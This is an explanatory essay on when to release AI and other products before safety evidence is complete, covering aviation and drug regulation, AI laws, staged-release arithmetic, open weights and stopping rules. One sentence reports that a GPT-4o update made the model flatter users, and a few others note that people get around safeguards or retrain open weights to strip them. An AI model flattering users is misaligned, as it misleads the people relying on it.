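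For more critical uses, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on what a developer should show. The developer has to check that its data are complete and representative of the operational design domain (ODD), then test the network throughout the ODD, including rare combinations and conditions such as snow and fog. It also tests the network on inputs from outside the ODD and inputs chosen to cause errors. It then checks that converting the network to run on the aircraft's computer hasn't changed its behaviour, since this kind of mismatch has made some robustness proofs false. EASA won't currently accept a system that keeps learning in service, because the test results would no longer apply to the system in use.

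The second part is a *generalisation bound*, a limit on how much worse the network may perform in use than it did in development. If the error rate is E_in on the training data and E_out in operation, the developer wants to show that

P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. One classic result gives

ε = √[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

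where n is the number of training examples and d measures how flexible the model is. Suppose d is 10,000, which is modest for a neural network, and δ is 5%. With 100,000 training examples, ε is 0.55. A network that made no errors in training could be wrong 55% of the time in use without violating the bound. Reducing ε to 0.03 would take 100 million examples.

EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks, and suggests using a large separate test set instead. A standard bound for a separate test set doesn't depend on d, and 100,000 test examples reduce ε to about 0.004. This is much tighter, but it only limits the average error rate. If the network always failed in a condition that made up 0.1% of flights, its overall error rate would rise by only 0.001, well below ε, so the developer also needs to test rare conditions. The bound is also far looser than aviation's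 limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, so it can't justify a critical use by itself.

The third part requires the developer to decide whether all this evidence is sufficient and, if it isn't, to add another layer of protection, such as a monitor with a conventional backup or the stored tables in the "safety nets" for collision avoidance.

EASA's guidance, which dates from March 2024, is not yet binding. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to support AI in the areas of aviation that the EU's AI Act covers. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes this proposal as the first of two stages. A new version of the guidance, which adds systems that operate with little or no human involvement, was open for comments until August 2026 (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a conference that September, EASA (2026)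 told other authorities to ask how an applicant will detect declining performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Until the new rules are final, applicants have to use conventional certification rules and negotiate how those rules apply to a neural network.

### Approval first, proof later

Medicine has the most experience of releasing products on evidence known to be incomplete. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to give *accelerated approval* to drugs for serious conditions. The manufacturer can get this approval by showing that the drug has an effect, such as shrinking a tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict that patients will live longer or feel better. It must then confirm that benefit in a further study.

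That study can fail, as it did with Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in February 2011 after a trial of 463 women, in which it cut births before 37 weeks by about a third. The agency expected this to mean healthier babies, and required a larger trial to find out. The results came in 2019:

| Outcome in 1,708 women | Makena | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Birth before 35 weeks | 11.0% | 11.5% |
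| Baby died or had a serious complication | 5.6% | 5.0% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. FDA staff proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, but the manufacturer objected, and the FDA didn't withdraw it until April 2023. The drug was on sale for 12 years, about four of them after the follow-up study had failed.

The FDA found no group that clearly benefited from the drug, and the manufacturer had promised to confirm a benefit. The manufacturer made the reasonable point that the drug might have helped only women at higher risk of premature birth. Most women in the second trial lived outside the United States, and their risk was much lower than that of women in the first. The process was slow because the drug stayed approved by default while the two sides argued.

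In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that the follow-up study be under way before it approves a drug, required manufacturers to report progress about every six months, and sped up the withdrawal procedure. The European Union has a stronger default because its *conditional marketing authorisation* lasts one year, and a manufacturer has to apply for renewal and account for any studies it still owes.

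Another part of the 2022 law deals with medical devices whose software changes after approval. Normally, a significant change needs a new submission to the FDA. The maker of an AI device can instead ask the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's guidance, which isn't binding, recommends three parts:

1. A description of each planned change.
2. The method for making and testing it, including the result it must achieve.
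3. An assessment of its benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that finds tumours in scans, and its plan allows retraining on images from a new scanner if the software still finds at least 92% of tumours. The company can release a retrained version that finds 94% without asking the regulator again, but not one that finds 90%. Using the software for a different disease would be outside the plan and need a new submission.

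This works well for a product with a narrow purpose. It would work less well for a chatbot, because an update can change behaviour that nobody thought to put in the plan. A plan based on OpenAI's own release tests would have allowed the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

### What the EU Code of Practice says about uncertainty

A developer can release a general-purpose AI model in the EU or the United States without a regulator's approval. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that chose not to sign it, such as Meta, must still obey the Act and show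 their compliance another way.

The code's safety chapter describes how a company should decide whether to accept a risk:

1. For each systemic risk, define measurable tiers, usually based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level.
2. Decide which tiers are acceptable, and explain why.
3. Compare the model with those tiers, leaving a safety margin.
4. Continue developing or selling the model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, add safeguards, restrict the model, or withdraw it.

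The safety margin has to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests didn't reveal everything it can do, and that people get around the safeguards. These requirements are sensible, since all three have happened with real models. But the code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, so the company chooses it and has to justify the choice. For the earlier model that scored 44% on hacking problems against a limit of 50%, a margin of 5 percentage points would allow the release and a margin of 10 would not.

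The company also has to send a report to the EU's AI Office, usually by the time of release, and update it if new evidence seriously undermines the report's conclusions. The Commission can then request information, test the model, and order the company to restrict or recall it. The Commission can act on the same evidence the company had, but usually only after people have started using the model.

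The code has no equivalent of the nuclear claim limit, and it could benefit from one. In the earlier example of a safeguard case, an AI system without safeguards would lead to 0.1 extra attacks a year, and the limit was 0.01. Suppose the code capped the share of attacks a company could claim a filter stops at 70%, as the nuclear limit caps what an operator can claim for ordinary software, unless outsiders had examined the filter thoroughly. The filter would then reduce the estimate only to 0.03, and the company would need a second, different safeguard, however well the filter did in the company's own tests.

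### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

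SB 53 doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, but the state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score was 34% and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice, but a regulator enforcing SB 53 has to work from those documents.

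The fines are also small. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. They also note that it's legally unclear what counts as a violation.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes before signing it in December, and the final law drops that ban and is much closer to California's. A new state office will oversee companies, which will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

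At the federal level, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

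| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | If a company doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Fines, restriction or recall |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | It must show compliance with the Act in another way |
| SB 53 | In force | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Signed, not yet in effect | From 2027, fines of up to $3 million |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No legal penalty |

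The auditors could be valuable, because so far AI companies have mostly decided how much outsiders may see. But the companies have to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first the auditors may have little to audit against except the companies' own policies. An auditor the company chooses and pays is also less independent than an inspector who can stop a reactor operator from loading fuel.

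### Should developers carry the burden of proof?

The best-known evidence for requiring developers to show that their products are safe is thalidomide. In 1960 a company applied to sell this sedative in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly refused to clear it because the safety data were inadequate, although nobody had yet shown that it harmed unborn babies. About 10,000 children worldwide were born with defects caused by the drug, but only 17 of the known cases were in the United States, where some doctors had received it for trials. The American figure would have been far higher if Kelsey had needed proof of harm to keep the drug off the market.

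Developers also know the most about their products and can most easily pay for studies. But once a product is on sale, as with Makena, the company can keep earning money for as long as the argument over it continues, so it has little reason to end the argument quickly.

Thalidomide is memorable because the FDA's refusal to approve it turned out to be right, but when a regulator delays a useful drug, the patients who die waiting are much harder to identify. *Accelerated Approval of Oncology Products*, by Johnson and colleagues at the FDA (2011), examined 47 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval. For the 26 in which later trials confirmed a benefit, the median time from accelerated to regular approval was 3.9 years. Requiring full proof first could have delayed patients' access to these drugs by years.

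Waiting for more evidence before approving drugs would have kept some ineffective ones off the market. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals for more than five years. Only 43% had been shown in further trials to help patients live longer or better. The early approvals may still have been worthwhile for people with no other treatment, but that is a weak argument for approving a product early when its failures harm people who never chose to use it.

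Delaying a new product can reduce safety when the product is safer than what it replaces. Computers allow better monitoring of a reactor, but Littlewood and colleagues found that proving software dependable enough for a licence had often been difficult and expensive. A regulator that demands strong proof that the new system is safe, but no proof for the old one, will sometimes keep the more dangerous system in use.

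Some evidence suggests that the burden also protects established companies. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Ariel Stern (2017) found that the first high-risk medical device of a new kind took 7.2 months (34%) longer to get approved in the United States than later ones, and that small companies were less likely to be first. She estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market. A large company can afford that more easily. SB 53's revenue threshold is one way to protect small developers, but it also exempts those with dangerous models from the main duties.

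Stern also found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and fell considerably once the FDA published clear guidelines for a type of device. At least some of the delay therefore came from uncertainty about what the regulator wanted. Dmitriev and colleagues similarly see the lack of updated rules as a major limit on the benefits of machine learning in aviation, though they don't measure the lost benefits. Stern's result suggests that a regulator can demand strong evidence and still avoid some of the delay critics expect by specifying early what evidence it will accept.

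## When is it right to deploy before the evidence is complete?

Waiting for better evidence deprives people of the product's benefits, but releasing early could harm them if the product turns out to be dangerous. A developer can weigh the lost benefits against the possible harm by comparing three plans: release to everyone now, release to a few people first, or wait and keep testing.

### What a trial is worth

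Suppose a company has a product that will be useful for 12 months and worth 10 a month to its users (in millions of dollars, say). There is a 2% chance that it has a serious defect, which would cost 1,000 if everyone used it. The *expected loss* is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, here 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. Full release is therefore worth

12 × 10 − 20 = 100

The company could instead give the product to 5% of users for a month, then release it to everyone only if no defect appears. The trial month brings a benefit of 0.5 and an expected loss of 1. If the trial always reveals the defect, the plan is worth

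0.5 − 1 + 0.98 × 110 = 107.3

If the trial never reveals the defect, the company loses most of a month's benefit and learns nothing:

0.5 − 1 + 110 − 20 = 89.5

A real trial is somewhere in between. If it reveals the defect with probability s, the plan is worth 89.5 + 17.8s, which exceeds 100 only if s is above about 59%. If the trial catches the defect half the time, the plan is worth 98.4, slightly less than releasing to everyone at once.

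Waiting a month for laboratory tests is worth 107.8 if they always reveal the defect and 90 if they never do. The *value of information* is how much the best plan improves when the company can learn something before deciding. For the perfect trial with users, this value is 107.3 − 100 = 7.3.

Whether a trial reveals a defect depends a lot on how many incidents the harm is spread across. If the defect would cause N incidents at full release, a trial with 5% of users would cause 0.05N on average. If the incidents are independent, the chance of seeing at least one is about 1 − e^(−0.05N).

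| How the loss of 1,000 would arise | Chance that the trial reveals the defect | Value of the staged plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 incidents costing 10 each | 99% | 107.2 |
| 18 incidents costing about 56 each | 59% | 100.1 |
| One incident costing 1,000 | 5% | 90.4 |

Staging is good at catching frequent, moderate harms and bad at catching a single disaster.

False alarms also reduce the value of a trial. If a trial catches every defect but leads the company to cancel a sound product 5% of the time, the plan is worth only 101.9. At about 7%, the plan is no better than full release.

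The 2% chance of a defect is also usually a guess, and a different guess can change the answer. At 1%, full release is worth 110, more than even a perfect trial. At 10%, it is worth only 20, while a trial that catches half of all defects is worth 50.

### When a small trial doesn't limit the harm

Some harms don't shrink with the number of users. One person could use an AI model to help start an epidemic, and one copy of a model could break into other people's computers. If the trial exposes everyone to the full loss of 1,000, its expected loss is 20 instead of 1. The staged plan is then worth 88.3 even if the trial always reveals the defect, because by then the disaster has happened.

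For this kind of harm, who the first users are matters more than how many there are. For example, OpenAI gave Astra's strongest cyber functions only to organisations it had vetted. Laboratory tests are another option, provided the laboratory really is isolated.

A one-month trial can't reveal a side effect that takes three months to appear, and a longer trial delays full release. In the example, a trial that always reveals the defect is worth 98 if it takes two months and 88.7 if it takes three. Both are worth less than immediate full release. But if the chance of a defect were 10%, even a nine-month trial would be better than immediate full release.

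### Releases that can't be undone

So far, the company has had no way to limit the damage after full release. Suppose it can withdraw a defective product after one month, when only a fifth of the harm has occurred. Full release is then worth

0.98 × 120 + 0.02 × (10 − 200) = 113.8

Being able to undo a release can be worth more than additional evidence, even from a perfect one-month trial, as long as the company notices the problem in time.

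A developer can't fully reverse a deployment once it has published the model's *weights*, the numbers that the model learned in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that hosting websites can remove a published model, which deters casual misuse, but anyone who kept a copy can continue to use and share it. The developer also can't make people install a fix. But publishing weights may increase the benefits of deployment as well as the risks, especially for researchers and small organisations that could never afford to train such a model.

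Giving a model's weights to only 5% of users does little to limit a trial, since any of them could pass on a copy. The developer can offer the model through its own website first and publish the weights later, but this may miss the main danger, because people with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and website users usually can't. The developer therefore has to test a version without safeguards. OpenAI did something like this before it published its gpt-oss models in 2025, and reported that versions retrained for harmful purposes stayed below its High capability thresholds.

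Economists have studied this kind of choice since *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered whether to develop an area of wilderness. Building on the land would destroy the wilderness permanently, so preserving it and deciding later has an extra value if people may learn more about what the land is worth. The OECD defines this *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

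Suppose the company in the example is deciding whether to publish weights. Publishing immediately is worth 100. Waiting a month is worth 90 if the company learns nothing and 107.8 if it learns for certain whether there is a defect. The difference of 17.8 is the quasi-option value. A company that ignores the chance to learn will publish immediately, even though waiting is worth more.

The value of information here is only 7.8. The quasi-option value is larger because it is measured against waiting without learning anything, which the company would never choose. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that the two values are distinct, and that some of the theory's conclusions change when partial development, such as a staged release, is possible. The argument for delay also fails if nobody expects to learn anything, since a company that postpones a release without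 running any tests only loses a month.

### Should driverless cars have gone on sale when they were 10% safer?

The best-known argument for early deployment is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. It compares letting people buy driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver against waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Their model estimates the number of road deaths in each future year, with and without driverless cars. In simplified form,

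deaths = miles × [a × r_car + (1 − a) × r_human]

Here, a is the share of miles that driverless cars cover, r_car is their death rate per mile, and r_human is the rate for human drivers. All three can change over time. Kalra and Groves say in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) that the model calculates what follows from the user's assumptions and doesn't predict how quickly the cars will spread or improve.

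They examined 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Driverless cars cover 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

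Early release saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures, and in the short run in most of them.

An initial 10% improvement in safety would account for very few of the lives saved. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer covered a tenth of all miles, they would save about 370 lives a year. If they were 90% safer and covered 80% of miles, they would save about 27,000. The argument for deploying early therefore depends on whether selling mediocre cars now is the way to get many excellent ones sooner.

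Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that self-driving cars could improve quickly without widespread deployment. Waymo's record is evidence against this, since the company achieved its low rate of injury crashes with fewer than 4,500 vehicles. It learned a lot on public roads, but through a staged release rather than by selling millions of cars that were barely better than human drivers. Part of Kalra and Groves's argument still holds, because starting later also delays the date by which most people have switched to self-driving cars.

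Kalra didn't recommend the 10% rule without reservations. She thought the right answer was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", since a public backlash after a bad crash could stop the whole industry. (RAND discloses that her spouse ran a company developing driverless vehicles, and says this had no influence on the report.)

### Replies to the 10% rule

Nobody could have applied the rule, because a 10% difference in deaths is too small to measure before release. By the method in RAND's own 2016 study, demonstrating that difference would take about 22 billion miles of driving, which is more than a century at Waymo's mid-2026 rate.

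Koopman and Widen (2024) add in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that even a correct comparison can mislead. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest, so a company can achieve a low rate by choosing safer roads. The improvement might also come entirely from automatic emergency braking, which human-driven cars can have too. The computer driver could then be making the car more dangerous even though the overall death rate is better than average.

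Koopman and Widen also objected that companies had driven too few miles to show anything about deaths. Waymo has since driven enough to partly answer that objection. Their warning about shared failures is harder to answer, because one faulty software update could cause many severe crashes before the company could reverse it, and a good record with earlier software is weak evidence that this won't happen.

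Their ethical objection is that a lower death toll can hide a transfer of risk. They imagine cars that halve the number of deaths but kill only children getting on or off school buses. Most people would find that unacceptable, especially if the company could fix the problem at reasonable cost. A similar transfer occurs if people today face extra danger so that future cars will be safer.

The objection about future benefits is strong against releasing cars that are worse than human drivers. It is weaker against RAND's rule, because today's road users would also benefit on average. Still, a company that can't measure a 10% improvement may release a car that is worse than human drivers, and pedestrians who never chose to take part would bear some of that risk. Koopman and Widen conclude that being safer overall is necessary but not sufficient for deployment.

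### Precaution and the British rule

In expected-value reasoning, a 2% chance of losing 1,000 is equivalent to a certain loss of 20. This reasoning makes sense for a company with many small, independent bets, because its gains and losses will roughly average out. It is harder to defend when a single loss could be too large for anyone to recover from.

The *precautionary principle* gives such losses more weight. In the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions of the principle forbid an activity until someone shows that it is safe. Applied strictly, these would stop the company in the example from ever releasing its product. They would also forbid both releasing and waiting when waiting is dangerous too, such as when the alternative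 to a driverless car is a tired human driver.

A more practical form of precaution limits the probability of disaster. Suppose the company may accept at most a 1% chance of the full loss. Releasing to everyone exceeds this limit, but a trial that catches the defect half the time just meets it. The trial halves the chance of disaster, and its expected value is 98.4, only 1.6 less than that of releasing to everyone. That seems worthwhile if the loss of 1,000 represents something irreplaceable, or if nobody has much confidence in the 2% estimate.

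British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, usually calls this "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a rock fall in a mine. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can leave out a safety measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the cost is net of anything the measure saves the company.

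In the example, a trial that catches the defect half the time reduces the expected harm from 20 to 11, a saving of 9. It costs 10.6 in lost benefits. An economist would therefore skip the trial, but 10.6 is not grossly more than 9, so the British rule would require it. If "gross" meant three times as much, the three approaches would compare like this:

| Rule | The company must run the trial if its chance of revealing the defect is |
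|---|---|
| Choose the highest expected value | At least 59% |
| Accept at most a 1% chance of the full loss | At least 50% (a weaker trial isn't enough to allow release) |
| Reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable | At least 22% |

The British rule suits products that endanger people who get little benefit from them, because it deliberately favours those people's safety over the company's costs. It also handles the school bus example well, because a carmaker couldn't use its good overall record to excuse leaving a known danger in place if the repair was cheap. But somebody still has to estimate the risk, and a company that underestimates it will judge many precautions unreasonable.

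### The evidence dilemma

Governments have a similar problem when they decide whether to restrict AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than evidence about its risks appears. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected. The report by Bengio and colleagues describes this dilemma but makes no policy recommendations. In July 2026, a UN scientific panel also warned that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

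Arrow and Fisher's reasoning suggests favoring actions that are easy to reverse and produce information. Rules on reporting incidents and publishing test results meet both criteria, and Bengio and colleagues note that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce such rules. A temporary restriction is also easier to reverse than publishing a dangerous model's weights. This is a reason to act sooner on open models, although restrictions meant to be temporary sometimes last for decades.

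People often judge a new open model by its *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to that posed by existing technology. This is reasonable for a single release, but small increases can add up over many releases. If each of ten releases increases the risk by 7%, the total roughly doubles, even though each developer can truthfully say its own model made little difference.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

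A staged release limits harm only if somebody is prepared to stop it. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, designed a method for software companies, whose guidelines for widening a release they describe as often ad hoc. It works like this:

1. Before release, set a budget for the total harm and the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it.
2. Divide that chance among the stages. With a 5% limit and five equal stages, each stage gets about 1%.
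3. After each stage, estimate the harm so far by comparing people who have the new version with people who still have the old one.
4. Give the next stage as many users as the remaining budget and the stage's limit allow. If the budget has run out, stop.

To apply a simplified version to the example, suppose the budget is 50 and the company accepts a 1% chance of exceeding it. The chance of a defect is 2%, so the company can include only 5% of users, whose combined loss would be 50 in the worst case. If it then runs a trial that would catch 90% of defects and finds none, the chance of a defect falls to 0.2%, and it can release to everyone. If the trial would catch only 40%, the chance is still 1.2%, and the company needs other evidence before it goes further.

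Salako and Muhammad describe a related method for driverless cars called "confidence bootstrapping", in which the company keeps early exposure small while safe driving builds up evidence for the next stage. Both methods are much better than widening a release whenever things seem to be going well. But Li and colleagues' basic model treats harm as an average over many independent users, so it would work for a fault that makes an app slightly worse for everyone but could easily miss one that does nothing for months and then causes a disaster.

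The company should also decide in advance how many trials it will run. Suppose a defective product has a 20% chance of looking clean in each trial, and the results are independent. If the company runs up to five trials and releases the product after the first clean result, it has a 67% chance of releasing it despite the defect.

Commercial pressure makes these commitments more important, because a company doesn't pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose the company in the example receives the whole benefit but bears only a tenth of any loss, and the trial reveals the defect. Going ahead anyway would bring the company 110 and cost it 100, a profit of 10, while everyone else would lose 900. The trial would have worked, but the company would have no financial reason to act on the result. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation would make it bear more of the loss, and many managers would refuse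 to release a product they knew was dangerous, but they would be deciding with customers waiting and money already spent.

Rivals add to the pressure because, as Bengio and colleagues note, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), Bengio said that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but describe themselves as locked in a race. If the company in the example permanently lost a tenth of its customers because of a month's delay, even a perfect trial would be worth only 96.5 to it. Society would lose much less, because those customers would be using a rival's product.

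A strict rule for stopping a release is easier to agree on beforehand, when nobody knows whether it will be triggered. The rule should specify what the company will measure, what result will stop the release, who will make the decision, and how quickly they must act. It also has to be hard to change, since AI companies have loosened some of their safety commitments in response to competition. Publishing the rule helps, and giving an outsider the power to enforce it would help more.

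The rule should also specify what happens if people disagree about the results. An AI company could copy the EU's one-year approvals for medicines and let access to a new model expire at the end of each stage unless the evidence justifies continuing. The company would then lose money during a long dispute, instead of earning it as Makena's manufacturer did.
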